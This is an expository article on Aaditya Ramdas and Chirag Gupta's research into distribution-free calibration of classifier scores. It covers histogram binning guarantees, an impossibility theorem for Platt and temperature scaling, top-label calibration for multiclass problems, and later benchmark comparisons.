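# Aaditya Ramdas's work on distribution-free calibration of classifiers

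## Before 2020: what calibrated confidence means and how it was sought

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who will default. Most classifiers also give each case a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.7 does not in general mean a 70% chance, though people tend to read it that way. Between 2020 and 2023, Aaditya Ramdas of Carnegie Mellon University, his doctoral student Chirag Gupta and their colleague Aleksandr Podkopaev studied how to correct scores so that they can be read as probabilities, and which corrections come with a proof that holds whatever the data look like.

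The work began when Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved in *Distribution-free binary classification* that a popular family of smooth corrections cannot have a distribution-free calibration guarantee, while corrections that sort scores into bins can. In *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) extended the guarantee to binning as practitioners do it. They then studied classifiers with many classes in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021). Finally, in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, Gupta and Ramdas (2023) addressed data that change over time. Gupta collected these results in his August 2023 thesis, *Post-hoc calibration without distributional assumptions*. Ramdas chaired the thesis committee.

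### Calibration and sharpness

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Suppose a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on many days. She is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of those days and her other percentages match the observed frequencies equally well.

To write this down, let X stand for everything known about a case, let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let f(X) be the probability that the forecaster reports. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated if

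E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

The left side is the average of Y among all cases that receive the same reported probability. Since Y is either 0 or 1, that average is the frequency of the event.

Gupta motivates calibration with the example of a bank that buys a risk model from an outside firm. The bank lends to anyone with a score of at most 0.1, and almost 95% of its borrowers repay. The firm then delivers a new model, the bank keeps its threshold, and only 80% repay. The new model may still rank applicants very well but need a threshold of 0.05. With calibrated scores, the bank could set the threshold from its own tolerance for risk, without asking the firm what the scores mean.

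Calibration is a much weaker requirement than knowing each case's true probability, E[Y | X]. Gupta and colleagues show that a forecast is calibrated if and only if someone could produce it by dividing the cases into groups, by any rule, and reporting the true frequency within each group. The finest possible grouping gives every case its own true probability, while the coarsest puts every case in one group and gives the overall base rate, E[Y]. So if 30% of borrowers default, a bank that reports 0.3 for every applicant is perfectly calibrated, even though its forecasts don't help it choose between applicants.

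A forecasting procedure with a proven calibration guarantee can also end up giving the same forecast every time. Gupta ran one on hourly rain records from Pittsburgh for 2008 to 2012, and after roughly 2,000 forecasts it always gave a 0.35 probability of rain. It had rained in about 37% of the records, and 0.35 was the nearest value the procedure could output.

These forecasts lack sharpness, the degree to which forecasts separate cases that differ in outcome. Sharpness is lowest for a constant forecast and highest for one that gives 1 before every wet hour and 0 before every dry one. Gupta describes the thesis as "validity-first", which means guaranteeing calibration by proof before seeking accuracy and other virtues. In practice, most of the sharpness has to come from the classifier that supplies the scores.

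### How to measure the error

Perfect calibration is out of reach with finite data, because even the base rate must be estimated. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the absolute gap between each reported probability and the true frequency among cases given that probability, averaged over all cases.

Gupta and Ramdas work through a small example in their binning paper. A classifier reports only two values. It reports 0.2 for 90% of cases, and the event happens in 30% of them. It reports 0.8 for the other 10%, and there the event happens 60% of the time. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is

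0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11.

The average error is 0.11, but the error is 0.2 for anyone who receives a report of 0.8. If those are the reports that lead to an operation or a refused loan, the average understates the error for the people affected, because it mostly reflects people about whom nobody had to make a decision.

The example shows the difference between two guarantees, each with a tolerance ε and a failure probability α. The first, which Gupta and Ramdas call marginal calibration, requires that the gap for a randomly drawn new case be at most ε with probability at least 1 − α. The two-value classifier meets this with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, since nine cases in ten have a gap of 0.1. The stricter guarantee, conditional calibration, requires that every reported value have a gap of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the data used for the correction. The two-value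 classifier fails this for any ε below 0.2. A bound on every gap is also a bound on the ECE, but the reverse does not hold.

ECE is difficult to measure on real data when a classifier can output any number between 0 and 1. Hardly any two cases share a predicted value, so there are too few to measure a frequency at, say, 0.7134. Practitioners therefore pool cases with nearby values and compare the average prediction in each pool with the observed frequency. Within a pool, opposite errors cancel. If half the predictions are 0.1 too high and the other half 0.1 too low, the pool's measured error is zero. Pooling therefore tends to understate the true ECE of classifiers with continuous output.

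### Correcting a classifier after training

Interest in the problem surged after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared an old five-layer image network with a modern 110-layer one in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. As a partial explanation, they suggested that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. They did not claim to have established the cause.

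The common remedy, post-hoc calibration, leaves the trained classifier unchanged. It uses n labelled cases held out from training, called the calibration set, to fit a function that turns each score into a better probability. This approach assumes that the scores rank cases in roughly the right order even where their values are inaccurate.

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, passes the score s through an S-shaped curve:

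corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)).

The parameters a and b are the values that make the observed labels in the calibration set most likely. Some versions use a transformed score instead of s.

Histogram binning, from Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan in 2001, assumes no curve. It goes as follows:

1. Sort the n calibration cases by score.
2. Cut the sorted list into B bins with the same number of cases in each, give or take one.
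3. In each bin, compute the fraction of cases with Y = 1.
4. When a new case arrives, find the bin that contains its score and report that bin's fraction.

If a bin holds six calibration cases and four are positive, every future case that lands in it gets a predicted probability of 4/6. The method is also called uniform-mass binning because the bins hold equal numbers of cases.

Gupta applied both methods to a model of credit card default. He first discarded enough non-defaulters that about a third of the remaining customers had defaulted, then trained the model on 10,000 customers and calibrated it on 5,000 others. Histogram binning used ten bins of about 500 customers each. Platt scaling gave a ≈ 4.7 and b ≈ −2.3, which imply approximately the following corrections.

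| Raw score | After Platt scaling | After histogram binning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the lowest bin runs from 0 to 0.19, and 24% of its customers defaulted. Platt's curve stays at or below about 0.20 across that range. It has only two parameters, so it cannot bend upward at the low end without fitting worse elsewhere, and a larger calibration set would not remove that limit.

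Binning can assign lower probabilities to higher scores. Customers with scores between 0.28 and 0.33 received a corrected probability of 0.34, while those in the next bin up received 0.29. With 500 customers in a bin, chance alone typically moves a frequency near 0.3 by about two percentage points, so the reversal may well be noise. Fewer bins would give steadier estimates, but every customer in a bin gets the same probability, so wide bins discard the score's information about differences within them.

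Temperature scaling works for classifiers with more than two classes. A neural network produces one raw number per class, called a logit. It exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number T before exponentiating. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. With T = 2, the logits become 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. One picks the T that maximizes the likelihood of the calibration labels. The order of the classes never changes, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. Histogram binning with many classes can change which class has the highest probability, so it can change the accuracy.

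### Evidence from experiments

By 2020 the case for these methods was almost entirely experimental. Guo and colleagues tested them on image and text classifiers, estimating ECE from 15 bins of equal width. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the 110-layer network started with an ECE of 16.53%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.26% and histogram binning to 2.66%. Matrix scaling, a related method with thousands of parameters, overfitted the 5,000 calibration images and raised the ECE to 25.49%. Histogram binning did better than temperature scaling in some tests, such as one on a dataset of car models, where it reached 1.74% against 2.35%.

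Results like these made temperature scaling the default. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) still call it the most popular method for calibrating classifiers. They note that the widely used Python library scikit-learn now includes it, but that little theory exists for it. They trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same one-parameter adjustment to test whether a set of forecasts was calibrated.

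A low ECE on one test set is weak grounds for trusting a classifier on the next, however, and the ECE estimates were also in doubt. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), Kumar and colleagues found that Platt scaling and temperature scaling were less calibrated than reported, and that existing techniques could not determine by how much. The error of histogram binning can be measured because binning reports only B different values. But to reach an error of ε, binning needs a number of cases proportional to B/ε², while the scaling methods need a number proportional to 1/ε². Kumar and colleagues proposed a hybrid that fits a curve and then bins the curve's output. On two image datasets, it had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning.

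The hybrid came with a theorem, but the theorem compares it with the best curve in the chosen family and makes assumptions about that family. The guarantee is therefore weak if every curve in the family fits badly. Gupta and Ramdas could find no finite-sample guarantee for histogram binning in its original form, which was by then twenty years old. Such a guarantee is a bound that holds at the actual sample size n, not only as n grows without limit.

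### What "distribution-free" promises

A distribution-free guarantee holds for every distribution the data could have, so it does not require the relation between score and outcome to be S-shaped, smooth, or even increasing. Gupta and colleagues ask for a correction that works for every classifier and every distribution. With probability at least 1 − α, the corrected probability must lie within ε of the true frequency among cases that receive it.

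The theorem still requires the substantial assumption that the calibration cases and the future case are independent draws from the same distribution. If a bank calibrates its model on customers from a boom and uses it in a recession, the theorem does not apply, however large the calibration set.

Besides calibration, the 2020 paper considers two other ways to express uncertainty about a case. Suppose the case is a loan applicant and α = 0.1.

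- A **calibrated probability** is a single number. If the applicant's is 0.3, then 30% of all applicants who receive 0.3 default.
- A **confidence interval** is a range for the applicant's true probability of default, E[Y | X], for example 0.25 to 0.35. The procedure that generates such ranges must capture the true probability at least 90% of the time.
- A **prediction set** is a list of possible outcomes: "repays", "defaults", or both. It must contain what actually happens at least 90% of the time.

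Confidence intervals and prediction sets are easy to confuse, but they can differ greatly. Suppose the true probability is exactly 0.5 in every case, as with a fair coin. With enough data, a confidence interval for that probability can shrink to the single point 0.5. A prediction set can never become that informative. If it may miss the outcome only 10% of the time, it can list a single outcome in at most 20% of cases, because a single guess is wrong half the time. It must list both outcomes in the rest.

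Prediction sets were the only form that already had useful distribution-free methods. These methods, called conformal prediction, work on top of any classifier. For confidence intervals, Gupta and colleagues relax the target, so that the intervals need only capture E[Y | f(X)], the true frequency among all applicants with the same score, rather than each individual's true probability. The definition of calibration uses the same quantity.

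## 2020 to 2021: which corrections can be guaranteed without assumptions

### The impossibility theorem

Anyone who has a calibration guarantee can construct a confidence interval of this kind, and vice versa. If a bank's reported probabilities are calibrated within ε with probability at least 1 − α, the range within ε of each report is a confidence interval for the true frequency of default. Conversely, a bank with an interval for every score can report the midpoints, and its error will be at most half the width of the widest interval. Gupta and colleagues could therefore study calibration by asking how narrow a distribution-free interval can be.

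Whether a correction can be guaranteed without assumptions depends on whether scores repeat. Many classifiers produce continuous scores, so two cases almost never share one. For such scores, Gupta and colleagues proved that an interval valid for the true frequency under every distribution must also contain the new case's label, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − α. The proof adapts an argument by Rina Foygel Barber.

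1. Draw a very long list of cases from the real distribution, say a billion applicants. No two have the same score.
2. Treat the list as the whole population. Draw the n calibration cases and the new case from it at random, putting each one back after drawing it.
3. In this artificial population, only one applicant has any given score. The true frequency of default at that score is therefore that applicant's own label.
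4. The intervals are valid for every distribution, including this one. So they contain the new applicant's label with probability at least 1 − α.
5. With 1,000 calibration cases, the chance of drawing anyone twice is about 1 in 2,000. If nobody comes up twice, the sample is just like one from the real distribution. The intervals must therefore contain the label there too, with almost the same probability, and a longer list removes the "almost".

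Now suppose the true probability is 0.5 in every case. The interval contains 0.5 with probability at least 1 − α and the label with probability at least 1 − α, so it contains both with probability at least 1 − 2α. Any interval that contains 0.5 and either 0 or 1 is at least 0.5 wide. The average width is therefore at least 0.5 × (1 − 2α) = 0.5 − α, no matter how large the calibration set is.

Platt scaling and temperature scaling are one-to-one, which means they give different corrected probabilities to different scores. They never merge groups of cases with different scores, so the true frequency in each group stays the same. If the corrected probabilities had a guaranteed error of ε, the intervals around them would also be valid for the original scores, and 2ε would have to be at least 0.5 − α. With α = 0.1, ε is at least 0.2. A bank that reported 0.3 could guarantee only that the true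 frequency was between 0.1 and 0.5, and more data would not narrow that range.

Platt scaling need not be off by 0.2 on ordinary data. It would do well even in the example where every probability is 0.5, because it would learn a nearly flat curve at 0.5. It fails on the artificial population in the proof, where the true frequency jumps between 0 and 1 from one score to the next without any pattern, so a report of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 for everyone. A sample of 1,000 cases looks the same in both situations, so the data alone can't guarantee that the correction is accurate. Proving that Platt scaling works requires an assumption about how the true frequency varies with the score.

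The theorem covers one-to-one corrections, including beta calibration, a three-parameter relative of Platt scaling. Gupta and colleagues conjectured that it extends to every parametric correction with continuous output. The theorem does not rule out a guarantee for isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing step function to the labels and so gives whole ranges of scores the same value. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) credits van der Laan and colleagues with later distribution-free guarantees for isotonic methods, which hold as n grows without limit.

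In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff, Barber and colleagues (2025) proved more broadly that any procedure, one-to-one or not, with a distribution-free guarantee of low ECE must usually return a piecewise constant function, with at most about n² different values for most cases. The result is restrictive only for tight guarantees, where the tolerance and the failure probability sum to less than about 0.05. It also allows a million values when n = 1,000, so it does not by itself require anything as coarse as ten bins.

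### A guarantee for histogram binning

Binning avoids the problem posed by the artificial population because it merges scores. Even if a bin holds a patternless mix of zeros and ones, it has a stable overall frequency of ones, which the calibration labels in the bin can estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the average label of m independent calibration cases in a bin has at most a 2e^(−2mε²) chance of differing from the bin's true frequency by ε or more, whatever that frequency is.

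Histogram binning uses the calibration scores to place the bin edges, then computes frequencies from the labels of the same cases, so the two steps are not independent. In 2020, Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the calibration set, using one part for the edges and the other for the frequencies. In 2021, Gupta and Ramdas proved that the split is unnecessary.

The argument is easiest to see with two bins. With 2m + 1 calibration cases that have distinct scores, putting the edge at the median score leaves m cases below it and m above. The median score gives no information about the lower cases except that their scores are below it. Given that score, they therefore behave exactly like m independent draws from the population of cases with scores below the edge. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the lower bin, and by the same reasoning to the upper one. Only the median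 case must be left out, because its score set the edge. The method therefore loses one label, whereas splitting would typically use a fixed share of the calibration set.

With B bins there are B − 1 such edge cases, and every bin keeps at least floor(n/B) − 1 labels, where "floor" means rounding down. For all the bins to be accurate at once with probability 1 − α, it is enough that each fails with probability at most α/B. Setting Hoeffding's bound equal to α/B and solving for ε gives

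ε = sqrt(log(2B/α) / (2(floor(n/B) − 1))),

with the natural logarithm. For B = 10, α = 0.1 and n = 2,900, each bin keeps at least 289 labels, and ε = sqrt(5.30/578) ≈ 0.096. Zadrozny and Elkan's original method includes the edge cases in the averages, which adds at most 1/290 and leaves the total just under 0.1. So with probability at least 90%, all ten reported values are within 0.1 of the true frequencies. This is the stricter, conditional guarantee.

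The marginal guarantee, for a randomly drawn new case, needs less data because only the bin that the case lands in matters. The formula uses log(2/α) instead of log(2B/α), and n = 1,500 gives an ε of about 0.1. This version requires every bin to report a different value, so Gupta and Ramdas add a negligible amount of random noise to the reports. They break ties between scores the same way.

Gupta and Ramdas suggest the following choices to balance sharpness against the guaranteed error. With α = 0.1, the formula gives these conditional guarantees for those choices.

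| Calibration cases (n) | Bins (B) | Guaranteed error (ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 20,000 | 22 | 0.06 |

These errors are small for a probability near 0.5 but large for a rare event. If a bank lends only to applicants with a default risk below 0.1, it cannot tell whether an applicant qualifies from an estimated risk of 0.08 with a possible error of 0.06.

### The credit-default experiment

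Gupta and Ramdas tested how much the split harms calibration in practice, using records of 30,000 credit card customers. They trained a logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, on 10,000 customers and applied Platt scaling using 5,000 more. From the remaining 15,000 they drew calibration sets of various sizes and test sets of 5,000, and repeated the draw 100 times. Each histogram method used ten bins. For each tolerance, they measured the share of test customers whose reported probability was within that tolerance of the observed frequency in their bin.

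The table compares the two versions of histogram binning on the marginal guarantee with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1.

| Version | Cases sufficient by the proof | Cases sufficient in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Split calibration set | 17,500 | about 1,000 |
| One set used for both steps | 1,500 | about 500 |

The 17,500 cases comprise about 8,000 to place the edges and 9,500 to estimate the frequencies. The total would be higher if Gupta and Ramdas had not assumed that one of the older proof's constants could be reduced from 2,000 to 100. Most of the gap between 17,500 and 1,500 comes from a better proof, but the method itself also improved. With 1,000 calibration cases and a tolerance of 0.05, the unsplit version was accurate for about 79% of test customers and the split version for about 63%. With 7,000 cases, the new bound matched the measured performance almost exactly.

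They also compared histogram binning with isotonic regression and with scaling-binning, the hybrid from *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. Isotonic regression did well on the marginal criterion but failed the conditional one, because some of its bins held few customers and had large errors.

Scaling-binning did better. In this experiment it used the same bins as histogram binning but reported the average Platt-scaled score in each bin instead of the observed frequency. With 7,000 calibration cases, histogram binning was more accurate. With 3,000, the two were close for tolerances above 0.05, and with 1,000, scaling-binning was nearly the best method. With 1,000 cases, each observed frequency comes from only about 100 labels, whereas the Platt-scaled scores draw on the 15,000 customers used for training and scaling. The result was similar when Gupta and Ramdas used 14,000 customers for training,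 1,000 for scaling and 1,000 for binning, which is closer to common practice.

### Should calibration end with binning?

The 2020 paper recommends some form of binning as the last step of calibration because of the guarantee. The credit data only partly support this advice. The comparison used one dataset and one simple classifier, every method started from Platt-scaled scores, and the method that relied on the fitted curve did best on the smallest calibration sets.

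A much larger comparison favours smooth corrections. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. They ranked methods by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which penalizes both miscalibration and lost sharpness. Binning can lose sharpness, but a one-to-one correction cannot, because anyone could reverse it and recover the original scores. The same one-to-one property rules out a distribution-free guarantee.

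On two-class problems, the three best methods on average were Platt scaling and two close relatives, each with two or three parameters. The differences were sometimes small. In the largest group of tests, 832 experiments with standard models on tabular data, the best method beat about 60% of the other methods, while leaving the scores uncorrected beat about half. Binning made the forecasts in that group worse than no correction, although it scored well on the usual estimate of ECE. Isotonic regression also did worse than a variant that replaces its steps with sloping lines, which suggests that the steps do harm.

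These findings are compatible with the impossibility theorem, which concerns the worst possible distribution. The benchmark covers datasets that people use, where the true frequency rarely jumps around as it does in the proof. However, Berta and colleagues ran every method with fixed settings, and binning might do better with the number of bins adjusted to n. Even so, the advice to end with binning is too strong as a general rule. Binning suits a user who must vouch for every reported value, has several thousand labelled cases and can accept ten or twenty distinct probabilities. For most other users, a smooth correction is likely to give better forecasts.

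Venn-Abers prediction offers a different distribution-free guarantee. It fits isotonic regression twice, once as if the new case's label were 0 and once as if it were 1, and returns both probabilities. One of the two is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell which without knowing the label. Gupta and colleagues doubted that this tells a user what to report. They also warned against reading the gap between the two numbers as a margin of error. With a single bin of 100 calibration cases, 40 of them positive, the two probabilities are 40/101 and 41/101. These are one percentage point apart, while the observed frequency typically differs from the true one by about five points by chance.

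Venn-Abers can still work well as a practical correction. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested five corrections, not including histogram binning, on 21 classifiers. On average, Venn-Abers reduced log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, by 14.2%, compared with 13.7% for beta calibration and 9.8% for Platt scaling. Berta and colleagues, by contrast, found that Venn-Abers barely improved on uncorrected scores for tabular data. The two results may differ because an average can reflect a few large gains, whereas Berta and colleagues counted how often each method won. Manokhin and Grønhaug also found that Venn-Abers improved the Brier score in only 54% of instances.

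They also found that correction often made the strongest classifiers worse. This may be partly because the calibration cases were taken out of the training data, which left the corrected classifiers less to learn from.

### Weaker measures of calibration

Rossellini and colleagues respond to the impossibility result by changing the measure. Their alternative to ECE, cutoff calibration error, looks at ranges of reported values instead of single ones:

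cutoff error = the largest value, over all intervals I, of |E[(Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) in I}]|.

The term 1{f(X) in I} equals 1 when the reported probability falls in the interval I and 0 otherwise. For the range 0.2 to 0.4, for example, the quantity is the sum of outcome minus reported probability over the cases in that range, divided by the total number of cases, including those outside the range. Errors at neighbouring values can cancel, so the patternless jumps in the impossibility proof have little effect on the quantity.

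Anyone can estimate this measure from a sample of n cases, whatever the distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within (20 + sqrt(2 log(1/δ)))/sqrt(n) of the truth. The constants are large, so guaranteeing an estimate within 0.1 of the truth with δ = 0.1 takes about 49,000 cases. In principle, though, a bank could fit any curve, check it on fresh data, and fall back on the base rate if the curve failed.

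A low cutoff error also helps with decisions. Suppose the bank refuses every applicant whose reported risk is above some threshold. Rossellini and colleagues prove that its average loss then exceeds that of the best single-threshold rule on the same scores by at most twice the cutoff error. A low ECE gives the stronger assurance that no rule of any kind would do much better, but this covers rules nobody would follow, such as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

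Like ECE, the cutoff error can be low even when a small group of applicants gets badly wrong reports. The conditional guarantee for histogram binning also limits the error for those applicants, provided they have their own bin.

The change of measure does not give standard Platt scaling a guarantee either. Rossellini and colleagues give an example with four equally likely scores in which the fitted curve stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because no S-shaped curve fits the true frequencies. They prove a finite-sample guarantee for isotonic regression and propose a modified Platt scaling with a comparable guarantee for large samples.

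Researchers are still working on the choice of measure. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) shows that extending the protection of cutoff error to every decision rule makes the estimation error shrink more slowly, with the cube root of the sample size instead of the square root. It proposes another measure to avoid most of this slowdown. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes a third, rankECE, which is also meant to be possible to estimate and useful for decisions.

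## 2021 to 2022: confidence that depends on the predicted class

A classifier that chooses among many diseases usually reports the most likely disease and a confidence in it. Suppose a patient learns that she most likely has disease D, with 60% confidence. She will want to know what fraction of patients given the same diagnosis with the same confidence actually had D.

Confidence calibration, the usual requirement when there are many classes, pools all predicted diseases and requires that 60% of the people told 60% for any disease have the disease named. Gupta and Ramdas argue that this pooled figure is of little use to the patient. They propose top-label calibration instead, where the "top label" is the predicted class.

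### Two patients with the same confidence

Their argument rests on an example with two equally common types of patient.

| Patient type | Predicted disease | Reported confidence | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| b | 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The pooled accuracy is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6, which equals the reported confidence, so the pooled error is 0. But the reported confidence is off by 0.4 for every patient. Measuring the error separately for each predicted disease and then averaging gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

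To state the two requirements, let c(X) be the predicted class, h(X) the reported confidence and Y the true class. Confidence calibration requires

P(Y = c(X) | h(X)) = h(X),

while top-label calibration requires

P(Y = c(X) | c(X), h(X)) = h(X).

The formulas differ only in that the top-label version also conditions on c(X), the predicted class. Gupta and Ramdas see no reason to leave it out, because anyone who reports a confidence also reports the predicted class. The relevant frequency is therefore how often the prediction is correct among people who received the same class and confidence. The error pooled across classes can never exceed the top-label error, because pooling only lets errors in opposite directions cancel.

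By the same principle, if a classifier reports a probability for every class, each class should occur at its reported rate among all cases given the same full list of probabilities. Gupta and Ramdas consider this infeasible to achieve or check with even four or five classes. Top-label calibration is thus a compromise, suited to users who read only the predicted class and its confidence.

Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version of the two-patient problem in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a ten-class counterpart of the CIFAR-100 photographs. For predictions made with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the average confidence was about 0.545, and the overall accuracy was nearly the same. But among these predictions, accuracy was only about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another.

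Those two accuracies are rough estimates. Nearly 92% of the 10,000 test photographs had a confidence of at least 0.9. The other 800 or so were spread over eight lower bins and ten classes, an average of about ten per combination. In the top bin, where the estimates are steadier, the pooled gap was about 0.01, while the gap for one class was about 0.05.

### Reducing many classes to yes-or-no questions

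Gupta and Ramdas achieve top-label calibration with the binary methods that already existed:

1. Split the calibration set by the class that the classifier predicts.
2. In each part, label a case 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Fit a binary correction, such as histogram binning or Platt scaling, to each part.
4. For a new case, keep the predicted class and pass its confidence through the correction for that class.

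The predicted class never changes, so neither does the classifier's accuracy. Leaving out the split gives a method for confidence calibration.

A related recipe gives class-wise calibration, which concerns the probability of every class, not just the predicted one. For each class l, with reported probability h_l(X), it requires

P(Y = l | h_l(X)) = h_l(X).

For each class, this method labels every case in the calibration set by whether it belongs to that class, then uses those labels to correct the class's scores.

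Most earlier work then rescaled the corrected probabilities to sum to one, which can undo the correction. If three classes have corrected probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, rescaling turns them into 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so a well-calibrated 0.6 becomes 0.5. Gupta and Ramdas skip the rescaling, and they know of no way to prove their guarantee with it. Their probabilities may therefore not sum to one, which is awkward for a user who needs to weigh the consequences of all the possible outcomes.

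### How much data the guarantee needs

With histogram binning as the binary method and at least k calibration cases in each bin, the expected top-label error is at most

sqrt(1/(2k)),

plus a negligible amount for tie-breaking noise. The bound is distribution-free, and "expected" means averaged over the possible calibration sets. With k = 50, the bound is sqrt(1/100) = 0.1.

As with two classes, each bin keeps at least k − 1 labels. The average of m independent zeros and ones differs from the true frequency by at most 1/(2 sqrt(m)) in expectation. For m = 49 this is about 0.07, which is below the bound.

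A guarantee that holds for every class and every reported value at once is much weaker. The conditional formula for two classes still applies, with the bins of all classes counted together. For n = 5,000 and α = 0.1, it gives an error of 0.28 with 50 cases per bin and 0.15 with 150.

The number of calibration cases needed grows with the number of classes. If each class has ten bins of 50 cases, ten equally common classes require 5,000 cases and a hundred require 50,000. Gupta and Ramdas recommend fixing the number of cases per bin at 50 to 150 and letting rare classes have fewer bins.

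They tried this on a dataset of seven forest types, one about 100 times as common as another. Only 183 of the 40,671 calibration cases were in the rare type's part. With 100 cases per bin, the rare type got a single bin, and its error was similar to the most common type's. With 50 bins for every type, the rare type had fewer than four cases per bin and a larger error.

### The CIFAR experiments

The main experiments used four image-classification networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each dataset was split into 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 with 15 bins. The largest error is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy for any combination of predicted class and confidence bin.

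| Top-label error | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Top-label binning | Rescaled binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-10, largest | 0.315 | 0.305 | 0.107 | 0.411 |
| CIFAR-100, average | 0.118 | 0.114 | 0.143 | 0.081 |
| CIFAR-100, largest | 0.436 | 0.300 | 0.291 | 0.397 |

On CIFAR-10, top-label binning had a lower average error than temperature scaling for all four networks. Rescaled binning did even better with 15 bins, but its results were erratic when Gupta and Ramdas varied the number of bins from 5 to 25. Top-label binning had a clearer advantage in the largest error, which was between 0.071 and 0.107 across the four networks, compared with at least 0.140 for every other method.

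Skipping the rescaling greatly reduced class-wise calibration error. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the error was 0.0050 with rescaling, 0.0028 without it, and 0.0046 for the uncorrected network, so rescaled binning was worse than no correction. On CIFAR-100, skipping the rescaling reduced the error from 0.0023 to 0.0016. Earlier comparisons had used the rescaled version, and Gupta and Ramdas blame the rescaling for binning's poor reputation with many classes. That can only be part of the explanation, since rescaled binning had the lowest average top-label error on both datasets.

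On CIFAR-100, top-label binning increased the average error for all four networks. For ResNet-50, the error rose from 0.118 to 0.143, while rescaled binning reduced it to 0.081. Gupta and Ramdas attribute the failure to a lack of data. Dividing 5,000 photographs among 100 predicted classes leaves about 50 per class, and 15 bins leave about three per bin. One class was predicted only 31 times, which leaves about two per bin. With three labels, a bin's estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the bound on the expected error is 0.41.

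The other binning results used far more data per bin. Top-label binning had about 33 photographs per bin on CIFAR-10. Class-wise and rescaled binning had about 333 per bin on both datasets, because they use the whole calibration set for every class.

Top-label binning on CIFAR-100 also left only about seven test photographs for each combination of class and bin. With seven photographs, even a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.8 would differ from the measured accuracy by about 0.13 on average, so some of the measured 0.143 is noise. The comparison may also have favoured the other methods, because Gupta and Ramdas measured those with bins of equal width, where photographs tend to cluster in a few well-filled bins.

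Gupta and Ramdas used 15 bins for every class to make the methods easier to compare, instead of following the advice to fix the number of cases per bin. With 50 cases per bin, a typical CIFAR-100 class would get a single bin, and every photograph assigned to that class would receive the same confidence. They expect binning to be competitive when there are at least 200 calibration cases per class and 20 per bin. For CIFAR-100, that means about 20,000 photographs, four times as many as they had.

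### Hundreds or thousands of classes

For classifiers with this many classes, *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) recommends pooling the classes. Its method, Top-versus-All, turns calibration into the binary problem of whether the prediction is correct, and fits one correction for all classes. With histogram binning, this is the procedure above without the split. The main tests compared Top-versus-All with the older approach of fitting a separate correction for each class.

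| Pooled error | Uncorrected | Binning, one correction per class | Binning, one pooled correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 | 6.04% | 9.56% | 1.02% |
| ResNets on ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 15.26% | 7.49% | 0.55% |

These are large improvements, but the measure would also give a perfect result for the two patients with true accuracies of 0.2 and 1.0. The paper objects to the top-label error because nobody can estimate it at this scale. With 25,000 ImageNet test photographs, each predicted class has about 25 photographs, or fewer than two for each of 15 bins.

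That is a sound objection to the measure, but it does not show that accuracy is similar across classes. With so little data, a pooled confidence may be the best available. It estimates the classifier's overall accuracy at that confidence, which may differ from its accuracy for the predicted class.

Binning also made confidence less useful for telling correct predictions from wrong ones. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time before correction. After pooled binning, this fell to about 85%, with ties counted as half. For uses that depend on this ranking, such as sending the least certain cases to a person, the paper recommends temperature scaling or isotonic regression.

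If the user needs a probability for every class, correcting each class separately works less well as the number of classes grows. Berta and colleagues compared the best method that corrects classes separately with the best that corrects them jointly. On tabular datasets with three classes, the separate method did better more often. The joint method did better once they included datasets with more classes, and it was far ahead on images. They always rescaled the separately corrected probabilities to sum to one and did not test top-label calibration, so their results don't show whether skipping the rescaling would help.

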